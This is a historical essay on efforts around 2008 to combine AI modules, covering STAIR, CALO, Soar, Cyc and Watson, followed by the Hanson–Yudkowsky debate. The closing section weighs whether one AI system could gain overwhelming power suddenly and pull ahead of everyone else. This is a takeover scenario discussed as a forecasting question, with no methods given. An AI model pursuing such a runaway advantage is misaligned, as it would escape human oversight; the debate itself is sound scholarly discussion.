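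Other branches of computing had used shared standards to reduce the work of connecting systems. The internet's protocols, for example, let any web browser work over any kind of network without either being designed for the other. Domingos called such a standard an interface layer and thought that the lack of one had perhaps limited AI more than anything else. Without it, researchers could connect their work to one or two other specialities but not to all of them, and combining many pieces became an "engineering quagmire".

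The arithmetic is correct, but the real saving is smaller because not every pair of modules needs a connection. A spam filter, for example, produces little that a motion planner could use. The shared language also has to express whatever any module needs to pass on. First-order logic can state general rules about objects but can't express degrees of certainty. Standard networks of probabilities can express certainty, but they cover only a fixed list of facts, so instead of one general rule about containers they would need a separate entry for each container and each object in it.

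Markov logic overcame both limitations in principle. Domingos and his colleagues had used it in the program Alchemy, and he reported that a few lines of Markov logic matched the best systems at text and database tasks, such as extracting information and deciding when two records described the same thing. He expected the language to be useful for vision and robotics too, but gave no results for them.

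He also warned that specialists were improving their modules in ways that might not help a combined system. For example, word error rate weights every word equally, so a speech group can reduce it while making its transcripts less useful to a program that has to act on them.

### Compounding errors

Suppose a household robot fetches a drink in five steps: it recognises the request, finds the cup, plans a path, follows it and grasps the cup. If each step succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, the whole task succeeds with a probability of 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. Improvements have very different effects:

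| Reliability of the steps | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| All five at 90% | 59% |
| One improved to 99%, the others at 90% | 65% |
| All five at 95% | 77% |
| All five at 90%, with one independent second try after each failure | 95% |

Researchers who spend years making one module almost perfect may therefore improve the robot only a little. Letting the robot retry a failed action helps much more, but it must first detect the failure, for example by using its camera to check whether its hand is holding a cup. This is a good reason to build modules that can check one another's work.

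Real failures are seldom independent. The robot would succeed 90 per cent of the time if all five steps failed on the same occasions, but only 50 per cent of the time if no two steps ever failed together. Retrying also helps less than the table suggests, because a robot that misheard a mumbled word once will probably mishear it again.

### Discarded alternatives

Many combined systems were pipelines, in which each module passed only its best guess to the next. For example, a robot's speech module might give "Bring me the cap" a probability of 55 per cent and "Bring me the cup" 45 per cent, while the camera shows a cup on the table and no cap. If people are nine times as likely to ask for something in view, the odds in favour of "cup" become 45 × 9 to 55, a probability of about 88 per cent. But if the speech module has passed on only "cap", the robot will look for a cap.

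The obvious remedy, passing on all the alternatives with their probabilities, can be impractical because there are too many. Bunescu (2008) studied a two-stage pipeline for analysing sentences in *Learning with Probabilistic Features for Improved Pipeline Models*. A tagger labelled each word with one of 46 grammatical tags, such as singular noun, and a parser then identified the word that each word depended on. A 20-word sentence has 46<sup>20</sup> possible taggings, or more than 10<sup>33</sup>.

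Bunescu's method avoided listing every possible combination of tags for a sentence. The parser used only a few tags at a time, so the method needed only the probabilities of those small combinations. But even four words can have about 4.5 million combinations of tags, so Bunescu ignored very unlikely tags and treated tags at distant positions as independent.

The parser found the correct link for 88.51 per cent of words when it received only the tagger's best guess, and for 88.70 per cent when it received the probabilities. Using the probabilities removed about one error in sixty. The gain was small partly because the tagger already tagged 96.25 per cent of words correctly, leaving few mistakes to recover from. Bunescu found that passing on probabilities helped more when the earlier stages were less accurate.

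A more ambitious approach is to solve both tasks at once, so that each can inform the other. Bunescu cited one experiment in which this improved both word tagging and noun phrase identification. He also cited a failed attempt to combine grammatical analysis with working out who did what to whom. Closer integration took more computation and did not reliably give better results.

### Deciding which module acts

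Modules can exchange information correctly and still work against one another. In the 1980s DARPA funded the Pilot's Associate, a set of programs meant to advise fighter pilots. A team at Lockheed built five expert systems and designed the communication between them in detail. When the team first ran them together, each system followed its own strategy, and they gave the pilot conflicting advice. The team then added a shared graph of plans and goals so that all five would work towards the pilot's aims.

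The simplest form of control is a fixed order of priority. A household robot might put avoiding collisions first, charging its battery second and errands, such as fetching a drink, third. If its battery ran low, it would then turn back to its charger even when it was one metre from the person waiting for the drink. A better controller would weigh a short delay in charging against a late drink, but it would need a common scale for the two and some of the knowledge inside both the charging and errand modules. As the number of tasks grows, the controller becomes as hard to build as any of the modules. Boss's engineers could settle such questions in advance because they knew that the car would only drive.

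Control also depends on timing. Thórisson pointed out that excellent software could be almost unusable in a robot if it was not designed to work in real time. For example, a planner that returns nothing until it has found the perfect path may finish after the obstacle has moved. One solution is an algorithm that can be stopped at any moment and still return its best answer so far, as Monte Carlo tree search does in Go.

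### Cassimatis's profusion problem

Nicholas Cassimatis, one of the three editors of the 2006 special issue, argued in his own article that these difficulties had a common source, which he called the "profusion problem". Human-level intelligence seemed to need so much knowledge and so many different methods that nobody could put them all into one system.

He illustrated the profusion of knowledge with a program that answers questions about football schedules. A user might ask for the date of the Pittsburgh Steelers' first game after the World Series, which requires knowledge of baseball. Replacing "the World Series" with "Thanksgiving" requires knowledge of national holidays, "my daughter's birthday" requires facts about the user's family, and "the next full moon" requires astronomy. The program's designers therefore cannot limit its knowledge to football. Even Lenat's Cyc, the largest collection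 of everyday facts, did not cover all the knowledge that might be relevant.

A program that holds a spoken conversation may use a hidden Markov model to recognise the words, a search algorithm to find the grammar, and logic or probability to work out what the speaker wants. Each task affects the others, since a guess about what the speaker wants helps to identify an unclear word. Cassimatis doubted that machine learning would supply all these methods, because training a neural network, for example, produces only a neural network. Researchers could combine several learning programs, but the combination could only choose among existing methods, not create new ones.

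Cassimatis thought that modules needed to do more than exchange messages. A motion planner considers many possible actions before it settles on a path. If another module has evidence that the floor ahead is wet, an ordinary modular system may give the planner this evidence as part of its input or reject its finished path. Cassimatis wanted the evidence to affect which action the planner explored next, and every other method to have the same influence at every step. This was hard because each method had its own data structures and order of work.

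His proposed solution was the cognitive substrate hypothesis, that a fairly small set of mechanisms, properly integrated, can support all of human-level intelligence. Under this hypothesis, if researchers solved the problems these mechanisms handle, they could adapt the solution to other subjects relatively easily. His first guess was that the set covered reasoning about time, space, parts and wholes, categories, causes, uncertainty, beliefs and desires.

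The main argument came from evolution. People can think about aeroplanes, parliaments and stock markets, none of which existed when the human brain evolved. Evolution is too slow to have produced special mechanisms for thinking about them, so people must use older ones, which probably evolved for dealing with physical objects and other people.

Cassimatis found support in linguistics and psychology. The linguist Ray Jackendoff had used one basic structure, in which something moves along a path, to represent events as different as John entering a room, John becoming drunk, a class lasting until 9 p.m. and $100 passing to John. In psychological experiments, people associated "push" with a horizontal picture and "respect" with a vertical one, as if respecting someone meant looking up at them.

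Cassimatis also tested the idea by using a program for physical reasoning to analyse grammar. The program treated each spoken word as an event, and phrases as larger events made of smaller ones. It decided whether the word "it" meant the dog or the cat using the same kind of reasoning that decides whether an object that disappears and a similar one that appears later are the same object. Once he had found these parallels, the parser needed no new algorithms. He had developed the Polyscheme architecture to provide the closer integration he wanted.

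The parser showed that one set of mechanisms could serve two seemingly unrelated subjects. But Cassimatis had worked out the parallels himself, and only assumed that existing research on analogy would help automate this step. Success in two subjects is also weak evidence that the same mechanisms would work in all the others. The evolutionary argument gives good reason to think that people reuse old mechanisms, but doesn't show which ones. The most important might be a powerful way of learning, rather than methods for reasoning about space or causes.

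### The case against relying on integration

One objection was that joining weak parts achieves little. The table of errors partly supports this, because rearranging a simple chain cannot make up for five unreliable steps. The Pilot's Associate also ran into this problem. Even after the team had coordinated the five expert systems, they lacked a general way to reason about geometry, such as recognising another aircraft's manoeuvre and predicting where it would lead. Cassimatis conceded that an earlier attempt to build language understanding from a few basic concepts had failed because no program could reason about space and causes as well as people do.

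In *Architectures for Intelligent Systems*, John Sowa called the results of integration disappointing. Commercially successful systems were still limited to special purposes, and more general ones had not got beyond "clever demos". He listed several possible explanations. Digital computers might be unable to simulate human intelligence, researchers might not yet have found the right architecture, or human intelligence might be too flexible for any fixed architecture to capture more than one aspect of it. The failures are consistent with all three, so they don't show that integration was the wrong aim.

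Another objection was that engineers design the connections between systems for a particular task, as Boss's team had for driving. A shared language would reduce this problem, but someone would still have to decide what information mattered for each new task. CCC's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a much later plan for American research, still listed a "Science of Integrated Intelligence" among its priorities, which suggests that no general theory had yet replaced case-by-case engineering.

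The most fundamental objection was that connecting modules does not normally enable a system to learn something that none of them can learn separately. Combining modules can produce a new ability, as when speech recognition and translation together make an interpreter. But if none of the modules can learn to play chess, people would normally have to build a chess module, and then another for the next game.

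Thórisson came to a similar view. In 2007 he had compared developing AI to building skyscrapers rather than growing a garden. Nobody knew of an algorithm from which intelligence would grow by itself, so he thought people would have to assemble it by hand for the time being. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I* (2009), he wrote that small successes in robotics had made people optimistic that assembly by hand would lead to general intelligence, and called that unlikely. *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI* (Muehlhauser, 2014) describes his later alternative, AERA, a system that expands its own abilities by reorganising itself.

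Thórisson changed his mind after spending years on integration, including work on Honda's ASIMO robot. But the slow progress of hand-built systems did not prove that they could never become general, because engineers could include a module that learns new skills and connects them to the rest of the system. The system's generality would then depend mainly on how well that module learned, and better connections between modules would not make it learn better.

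## Systems built to combine abilities

By 2008 several large projects were trying to combine abilities in one system. A robot at Stanford fetched objects on spoken request, and an office assistant funded by DARPA learned from its user's e-mail and meetings. Cognitive architectures, the knowledge base Cyc and IBM's question-answering machine Watson were each built on a different idea of what the parts should share. The projects can be compared on whether adding a part improved the others, and on whether the whole system could learn a task that nobody had planned for.

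### STAIR and the stapler

The STanford Artificial Intelligence Robot (STAIR) had an arm, cameras and laser scanners on a wheeled base. Andrew Ng led the project, whose long-term goal was a home assistant that could tidy rooms, use a dishwasher and prepare meals. In his talk *STAIR*, Ng described the project as an attempt to reverse a 30-year trend of working on fragmented sub-fields.

In a 2007 demonstration, a person asked the robot to fetch a stapler from another room. Quigley, Berger and Ng (2007), in *STAIR*, explain how 21 programs on three computers carried out the request:

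1. A microphone program streamed sound to a speech recogniser. When it recognised a command, it passed the text to a central program called the director, and a synthetic voice acknowledged the request.
2. The robot used its laser scanner to work out where it was. One planner chose a route that kept well clear of walls, and another steered round obstacles on the way.
3. In the right area, the robot turned and zoomed a camera to take close-up pictures of parts of the scene, because objects are much easier to recognise at high resolution.
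4. A program trained on labelled pictures of household objects chose a point at which to grip the stapler. There were no staplers in its training pictures, but it had learned visual features that many objects share.
5. The robot drove back and handed over the stapler.

The programs exchanged messages through a framework called Switchyard. A message could be an image, a map, a list of points along a route or a line of text. For each demonstration, people wrote a file listing which programs to start and which outputs to connect to which inputs. This let four or five teams build and test their parts separately. But Switchyard, like Thórisson's OpenAIR, only delivered messages, so the teams still had to agree on what each one meant.

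The parts that controlled the arm were more closely integrated. Saxena, Wong and colleagues (2007), in *A Vision-based System for Grasping Novel Objects in Cluttered Environments*, describe a learned program that passed on several possible grips instead of only its best guess. Another program then compared them with the positions the arm could reach and chose the combination with the lowest value of

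*d*<sup>2</sup> − *μa*

Here *d* is the distance between the suggested grip and a position the hand can take, *a* measures how well the hand's angle matches the suggested angle (1 is a perfect match), and *μ* sets how much the angle matters. Suppose *μ* is 10 and the robot is reaching for a martini glass. The hand can get within 1 centimetre of a grip on the neck with an angle match of 0.9, which gives 1 − 9 = −8. It can get within 3 centimetres of a grip on the rim with a perfect angle match, which gives 9 − 10 = −1. The program chooses the neck. If the path planner finds no clear route to that grip, the program tries the next best.

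The planner also allowed for errors in the robot's vision. It accepted a path that crossed one or two points recorded as obstacles, because real obstacles usually produce clusters of points and an isolated point is more likely to be noise.

In uncluttered scenes the robot grasped 87.8 per cent of objects it had not encountered before. A second robot, STAIR 2, grasped 80 per cent of plates and 60 per cent of cereal bowls. The original robot succeeded with 80 per cent of items when unloading a dishwasher, with results ranging from all five plates to three of five mugs. Each kind of object was tried only five times, so one more success or failure would change its success rate by 20 percentage points.

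The evidence that the robot could complete the whole errand was a video, with no success rate. If speech, navigation and vision had each worked 90 per cent of the time and grasping 87.8 per cent, and the failures had been independent, the robot would have brought back the stapler about 64 per cent of the time.

There is better evidence on the effect of adding a part. In *High-Accuracy 3D Sensing for Mobile Manipulation* (2009), Quigley, Batra and colleagues gave the robot a laser scanner that measured shapes to within about a millimetre. They tested its object detector on pictures of cluttered offices, using the F1 score, which combines the share of objects found with the share of detections that are correct and has a maximum of 1. The scanner raised the score for staplers from 0.371 to 0.662 and for mugs from 0.798 to 0.932, but made almost no difference for paper cups.

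The team then sent the robot through four offices to count mugs. With the scanner, it found 24 of 25, with no false detections. From images alone, the detector found 15 and reported 19 that did not exist. The scanner also helped the robot open doors, which required it to position its hand to within a centimetre or two. But people had marked the doors and desks on the map, and had written the plan that combined navigation, door opening and detection into a stocktaking job.

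Ng thought it would take a decade before he could confidently ask STAIR to rummage through a drawer for a piece of paper, according to Stanford Magazine's *A Multitasking Machine*. *AI Comes Of Age* (Anthes, 2009) reports his view that AI's separate fields had become mature enough to integrate, but that computers as intelligent as people might be more than 100 years away.

The project's most lasting product was probably the Robot Operating System, a message-passing framework that Stanford and the company Willow Garage went on to develop and many robotics groups adopted. Grasping remained imperfect for much longer. *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation utilizing Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a robot using large pretrained models succeeded in 259 of 296 trials (87.5 per cent) of picking up dishes and stacking cups. That is almost the same as STAIR's rate for uncluttered scenes, but the newer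 robot was working in real kitchens.

### CALO, an office assistant that learned

STAIR combined abilities that a robot needs for one errand. CALO, the "cognitive assistant that learns and organizes", combined many learning programs that all observed the same person at work. The research institute SRI International ran CALO from 2003 to 2008 under DARPA's Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL) programme.

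According to MIT Technology Review's *Software That Learns from Users* (2007), CALO organised information about the user's colleagues and projects, turned meetings into to-do lists and appointments, and learned routine tasks such as buying books online. Its scheduling program, for example, suggested several meeting times and updated its estimate of the user's preferences based on the one they chose.

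The researchers expected CALO's learning components to improve one another's performance. CALO could learn from patterns in e-mail who worked on which project and which documents they shared. The speech recogniser could then use those people's names and the project's jargon when it transcribed a meeting. The idea was sensible because recognisers did badly on meetings and unfamiliar names, but the article gives no error rates to show how much it helped.

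Learners that study the same person can also reach contradictory conclusions. Domingos and others worked on an engine that combined logic and probability to keep CALO's beliefs consistent. For example, the e-mail learner might assign a 70 per cent probability to Ann leading a project, and the meeting learner a 60 per cent probability to Bob leading it, while a rule requires each project to have exactly one leader. If the two estimates are independent, the probability that Ann leads and Bob does not is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that Bob leads and Ann does not is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The rule excludes every other case, so the probability that Ann is the leader becomes 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61 per cent.

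CALO had to take a test every year. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, describes 153 questions of the kind an administrative assistant might face, which CALO answered after a period of use. Evaluators compared a version that had learned during this period with one that had not. The comparison mattered because a well-programmed assistant could answer many questions without learning anything.

DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2008) reports that in 2007 the programme's assistant used what it had learned to prepare briefings, prioritise e-mails and find relevant documents. The sheet gives no scores, so it is weak evidence of how much learning improved the assistant.

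DARPA's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet (R-2 Exhibit)* (2006) included a plan to develop techniques for learning in one domain and applying the knowledge in a "new unanticipated domain". This would have been transfer in the full sense, but no such result appears among the achievements for 2007.

The $150 million often quoted for CALO is a reasonable estimate for CALO alone but looks too low for the whole five-year PAL programme. It is not always clear which the figure covers. SRI gives it in describing PAL, which also paid for RADAR, a smaller assistant project at Carnegie Mellon. In the first phase, DARPA (2003) awarded SRI $22 million and Carnegie Mellon $7 million. The budget line that contained PAL came to $47.8 million in 2005 and $52.7 million in 2006, and PAL alone came to $39.2 million in 2007 and $34.1 million in 2008, making about $174 million over the four years. If CALO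 kept its initial share of about three-quarters, it received about $132 million of this, in addition to its funding before 2005.

Parts of the work reached users. SRI made a reduced version, CALO Express, that worked with Microsoft Outlook and PowerPoint. DARPA's *Personal Assistant That Learns (PAL)* reports that the Army built elements of the programme into its Command Post of the Future, which combines several sources of data in one display. Funding for PAL continued after CALO ended, at $27.3 million in 2009 and $26.3 million in 2010, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2010).

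CALO's best-known descendant is Siri. SRI created the company in 2007 from its work on virtual assistants, and Adam Cheyer, who had helped lead CALO, was one of the founders. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone the next year. Siri handled a limited set of requests, such as finding a restaurant or checking the weather, by recognising what the user wanted and calling a suitable web service. It kept CALO's aim of offering many services through one assistant but gave up most of the ambitious learning. This made it much easier to turn into a product, but engineers had to add each new kind of request.

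### One decision cycle in Soar

The teams behind STAIR and CALO looked for ways to connect separate programs, but the designers of a cognitive architecture start with a framework and try to build every ability within it. Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed from the early 1980s, is one of the oldest and most thoroughly tested cognitive architectures.

Soar has a working memory that describes the current situation and a long-term memory of if-then rules. An operator is an action the program can choose, either in the world or in its own reasoning. Suppose Soar controls the household robot whose battery runs low when it is one metre from the person waiting for a drink. A decision cycle would go as follows:

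1. The sensors add facts to working memory: the battery is at 15 per cent, the robot is holding a drink, and the person is one metre away.
2. Every rule whose conditions match adds its conclusion, and this continues until no rule has anything to add. One rule concludes that the battery is low. Another then proposes the operator "recharge", while a third proposes "deliver the drink".
3. Other rules add preferences, such as that one operator is better than another or that an operator is unacceptable.
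4. A fixed procedure uses the preferences to select a single operator.
5. Rules for that operator change working memory or send commands to the motors, and the next cycle begins.

If the robot has no rule for choosing between recharging and delivering, Soar reaches an impasse. It then sets up a subgoal of choosing between the two operators and runs the same cycle on that subgoal. It might simulate both choices and find that delivering first delays charging by a few seconds, while charging first delays the drink by an hour. This produces a preference for delivering, which ends the impasse.

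Soar then learns from the result by a process called chunking. It traces which facts led to the preference and stores them as the conditions of a new rule. The rule might be that if the battery is low but above 10 per cent, and the person is within two metres, delivering is better than recharging. The next time these conditions are met, the robot chooses without an impasse.

This design solves much of the problem of deciding which module acts. Programmers do not have to write a separate controller with knowledge of every module, because rules about batteries, people and drinks all contribute preferences to the same decision. A new rule can affect any later choice that meets its conditions. The robot can also reason about a conflict that its programmers did not foresee, if it has enough knowledge to simulate the options.

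But the knowledge in Soar programs usually came from people. In a large US military exercise in 1997, Soar programs flew about 700 simulated aircraft missions over two days. This showed that one architecture could handle flying, tactics and radio communication together, but developers had written more than 5,000 rules for the programs. Chunking mostly saves conclusions that Soar can already reach by slower reasoning, so it makes a program faster without adding much new knowledge about the world.

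Laird presented several additions to Soar at the Memphis conference in 2008, including learning from rewards, a memory for general facts, a memory for past events and a form of mental imagery. Each had its own mechanism, which suggests that after 25 years Soar's designers no longer expected rules and chunking to be enough. In the following decade, Laird's group used Soar to learn dozens of simple games and puzzles from instructions in restricted English. This required a teacher and a set of basic concepts, but no new code for each game.

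### What other architectures shared

ACT-R, which John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon, is mainly a theory of the human mind. Separate modules handle vision, movement, memory and goals, and each shows the rest of the system only one item at a time. A central set of rules reads these items and carries out one rule about every 50 milliseconds. How easily a fact comes to mind depends partly on its past use, through the formula

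*B* = ln(*t*<sub>1</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + *t*<sub>2</sub><sup>−0.5</sup> + …)

where each *t* is the time since one use of the fact. A fact used 25 and 100 seconds ago has a sum of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, while one used only once, 16 seconds ago, has 0.25. The first is slightly easier to recall, although the second is more recent. Researchers tested ACT-R by comparing its response times and errors with people's. A good match is evidence for the theory, but a program can match human performance on many laboratory tasks without being able to learn a new job.

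ICARUS, from Pat Langley's group at Stanford, was built around physical action. Its shared core was two hierarchies, one of concepts for recognising situations and one of skills for changing them. When it had no skill for reaching a goal, it worked backwards from the goal to find a solution and stored that solution as a new skill. The group tested it on tasks such as driving in a simulated city.

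Stan Franklin, at the University of Memphis, based LIDA on a psychological theory in which many unconscious processes compete for attention. The winning information goes to every module at once, and each can respond to it or learn from it. An earlier version corresponded with US Navy sailors by e-mail to find them new postings.

The specialist programs in Cassimatis's Polyscheme shared a focus of attention. At each step, they all evaluated the same proposition, such as "the cone behind the screen is the one she means", each using its own methods and data. Any specialist could also suggest what to evaluate next. Cassimatis intended this design to let a piece of evidence affect another method's reasoning while that reasoning was still under way. He and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory used the approach in a robot that followed the instruction "go to the cone" when there were two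 cones and the speaker could see only one. The robot simulated the speaker's view to work out which cone she meant.

OpenCog, which Goertzel and colleagues released as open-source software in 2008, stored its knowledge in a network of concepts and links, each with numbers for how likely and how important it was. Logical reasoning, evolutionary search and other methods all worked on the same network. Goertzel expected that when one method got stuck, another could often help, an effect he called cognitive synergy. This was still largely unproven in 2008. Early applications included virtual pets that learned tricks.

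Researchers on these architectures disagreed about whether the core should be rules, skills, attention or a network of knowledge, and they seldom tested their programs on the same tasks. They therefore had no common measure, like word error rate in speech recognition, for comparing one core with another.

### Cyc and the shared store of knowledge

Lenat's Cyc project was building a shared store of common-sense knowledge that any program connected to it could use. Its staff had been entering everyday facts and rules in a logical language since 1984. By 2006 Cyc contained more than two million assertions about roughly 250,000 terms, and by 2008 the work had taken about 900 person-years.

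Cyc divided its knowledge into contexts called microtheories, because a single consistent list of facts would have been impossible to maintain on this scale. One microtheory could state that nobody can fly unaided and another that Superman can, and no contradiction arose as long as the program reasoned within one at a time. Cyc also had hundreds of special reasoning methods for common kinds of question, since a general logical search through millions of assertions would have been far too slow.

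One application helped medical researchers at the Cleveland Clinic search patient records. A researcher typed a question, Cyc translated it into logic with the researcher's help, and the program worked out which database entries would answer it. Cyc could supply facts that the databases did not state, such as that an operation takes place while the patient is alive, or that a complication follows the treatment that caused it. Lenat reported that medical queries used an average of 1,800 general assertions each.

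The figure supports Lenat's argument that even specialised questions depend on general knowledge. But it is the number of assertions Cyc used, and a program designed differently might have answered the same question with far fewer. A stronger test would be to remove the general knowledge and count how many answers became wrong.

A trial in 2003 came closer to such a test. Three teams encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook, and their programs then answered new examination questions. Cycorp's program could also draw on its huge store of everyday knowledge, but it did no better than the other two. Chemistry examinations may need little common sense, so the store could still be useful in other subjects.

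Critics had doubted Cyc for years. Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, tested it with some elementary questions at a demonstration in 1994 and found gaps that were hard to predict. Two decades later, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus noted that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc knew and could do. Others, including Halevy and colleagues, preferred to have programs learn from text. Lenat's reply to this view was that a program learns more easily the more it already knows, so people had to supply the first few million facts by hand. The economist Robin Hanson was among those who defended the project in 2008.

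Cyc's knowledge was general in the sense that a fact entered for one purpose could help with another. But storing the fact that a cup has a handle would not have enabled Cyc to pick up a cup, and Cyc could not connect its term for a cup with a camera image unless somebody built a vision program to do so.

### Watson and its learned weights

In 2007 an IBM team led by David Ferrucci began work on Watson, a system for answering clues on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The clues cover almost any subject and often contain puns. The team estimated that winning players typically answered 40 to 50 per cent of a game's clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. A machine competing with them therefore also needed a way to decide which clues to leave unanswered.

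Watson produced many possible answers to a clue and collected evidence for each. Given the invented clue "This Polish-born scientist won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences," it would first work out that the answer should be a scientist. It would then search a collection equivalent to about 200 million pages and list candidates such as Marie Curie and Linus Pauling, whose prizes were for chemistry and peace. More than 50 kinds of scorer would assess each candidate. One might check whether it was the right type of thing, another whether the dates or places fitted, and another how closely a passage's wording matched the clue.

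The scores were on different scales, and some were much more reliable than others. Watson combined them by logistic regression, as some spam filters did with words. It learned a weight for each score and converted the weighted total *s* into a probability.

Suppose there are only three scorers, for type, birthplace and wording, with weights of 2, 3 and 1, and a constant of −4:

| Candidate | Type | Birthplace | Wording | Total *s* | Probability |
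|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Linus Pauling | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 27% |

Watson would rank Curie first and probably press its buzzer, since it answered only when its confidence was high enough for the state of the game. The real system worked on the same principle but used hundreds of scores and several rounds of merging.

This addressed one of the main obstacles to integration. Programmers could add a new scorer, run the program on thousands of old clues with known answers, and let training determine the scorer's weight, which would be close to zero if the scorer was useless. They did not have to translate every scorer's output into a common language or decide how far to trust it. Ferrucci's team considered the method of combining techniques far more important than any one technique.

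A single processor would have needed about two hours to answer a clue, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores and cut the time to about three seconds. In February 2011 the combined system, Watson, beat two of Jeopardy!'s greatest champions, finishing with $77,147 against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter.

However, the program had learned how to weight evidence from *Jeopardy!* clues, which call for short factual answers. To use it in medicine, IBM had to find new sources, write new scorers and collect new questions with correct answers. One of the best-known attempts, with the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, cost the hospital about $62 million and ended without reaching routine use. Managerial problems contributed to that result, so it doesn't clearly show how well the technology worked.

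### Better parts and unplanned tasks

The five approaches did not fail in the same way:

| System | Did adding a part improve the others? | Could the whole learn an unplanned task? |
|---|---|---|
| STAIR | Yes: a 3D scanner improved object detection and door opening | No: it could grip unfamiliar objects, but people wrote each errand |
| CALO | The team intended this, but published little evidence of the effect | Partly: users could teach it new office routines |
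| Soar and other architectures | Often, because the parts shared a memory or a focus | Partly: they could combine what they knew, most of which people had supplied |
| Cyc | New facts could support old ones, but no one measured the gain systematically | It could answer unplanned questions, but not acquire new skills |
| Watson | A new scorer improved the final answer, but not the other scorers | No: each new task needed new training and much new code |

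Adding parts was often worthwhile. STAIR's scanner and Watson's scorers, for example, both produced large gains. But these gains came on tasks their makers had already chosen, and they were easiest to show where somebody could define a correct answer in advance.

Learning also covered only a narrow part of what these systems did. STAIR learned where to grip, CALO learned one person's habits, Watson learned how much weight to give each scorer, and Soar learned to skip reasoning it had already done. In most cases, people had decided what kind of thing the system could learn.

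DARPA was funding a more direct attempt to combine abilities, the Integrated Learning programme, in which planning, reasoning and simulation components worked together to learn a complicated job by watching an expert do it. By the end of 2007, according to DARPA, the systems could learn to plan the use of airspace or the evacuation of wounded soldiers from a single demonstration, and evaluators had compared their learning with that of human novices. Learning from one example was a considerable advance on systems that needed thousands. But the developers knew beforehand which two jobs the systems would learn, and had given them knowledge about aircraft to start with.

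## The 2008 dispute over what general intelligence required

The combined systems of 2008 could learn only the kinds of things their makers had planned for. Among researchers who wanted a system without that limit, some thought it would take thousands of separate improvements, while others expected a few deep insights into how thinking works to be enough.

Whether general intelligence required thousands of small improvements or a few insights would affect how AGI arrived. Small improvements would take many people a long time, and most would leak out or be sold, so several makers would have systems of similar ability and the rest of the world would have some warning. A few insights could come quite suddenly to one group, which might pull far ahead before anyone could copy it.

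The fullest argument over what general intelligence required took place in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky both wrote for. Hanson, an economist who had spent nine years as a computer researcher, argued that it would take many small improvements. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the institute now called MIRI, thought it would take deep insights. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the posts with some of the comments. "Foom" was their word for a sudden, runaway increase in an AI's abilities.

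Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and that it would matter enormously. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded system might go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and believed Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10 per cent.

### Engelbart's tools

Hanson began by imagining a company, UberTool, that develops a set of tools that improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

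The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for making better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed about a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had been able to see modern software. He wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of makers and users. He asked why a small team of AI programs should succeed where Engelbart's had failed.

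Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not made Engelbart's own team much faster at engineering. He compared them to bonds that pay too little interest to buy many more bonds. An AI could also redesign its own design process, whereas a mouse does not change its user's brain. This difference is real, but it does not establish that an AI would get a better return on its improvements than Engelbart did.

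Hanson also used history to predict who would benefit from machine intelligence. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every rival, but farming and industry left much smaller gaps between the leaders and everyone else, mainly, he thought, because information leaked and standards were shared. He expected machine intelligence to follow the pattern of farming and industry. It might cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month, but many competitors would grow together.

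Yudkowsky distrusted projections of this kind because all the recorded economic growth came from human brains running at the same speed. If engineers could think a million times faster, he argued, progress ought to speed up too, regardless of the earlier trend. Hanson put the chance that the historical pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

### The exchange about Cyc

They argued more specifically about Lenat's career. Before Cyc, his hand-built store of everyday knowledge, Lenat had written Eurisko, a program that modified its own rules of thumb. In 1981 and 1982 he used it to win a national tournament for designing fleets of imaginary warships. Yudkowsky thought that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc.

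Hanson objected that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously what Lenat, its author, had learned from it. By Hanson's summary, Lenat had concluded that "AIs learn slowly now mainly because they know so little", and had turned to Cyc for that reason. Hanson conceded that Cyc still had only a small fraction of common-sense knowledge and gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon. But no other collection came near it in size, and he thought serious AI projects would want to import its contents.

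Yudkowsky answered that Cyc contained almost no knowledge to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random code and checking what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as well as before. Cyc could check the consistency of some simple logical statements and perhaps count, but nothing would connect its code for Paris with the city.

Hanson replied that people would fail the same test. If someone replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random one, you could no longer hold a conversation, but that would be a terrible way to measure what you knew.

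Yudkowsky argued that a trainer could teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "is capital of" and "France" in the right order, but could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Yet he considered a chimpanzee's brain far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson replied that computers already did many things that no one could train a chimpanzee to do. He said that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to develop first, and that "surely we just don't know".

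Yudkowsky had the stronger argument about whether stored sentences amount to understanding. But Hanson's main claim, that a general system would need an enormous amount of content, did not depend on Cyc understanding anything. It could be true even if typing the content in was the wrong way to supply it.

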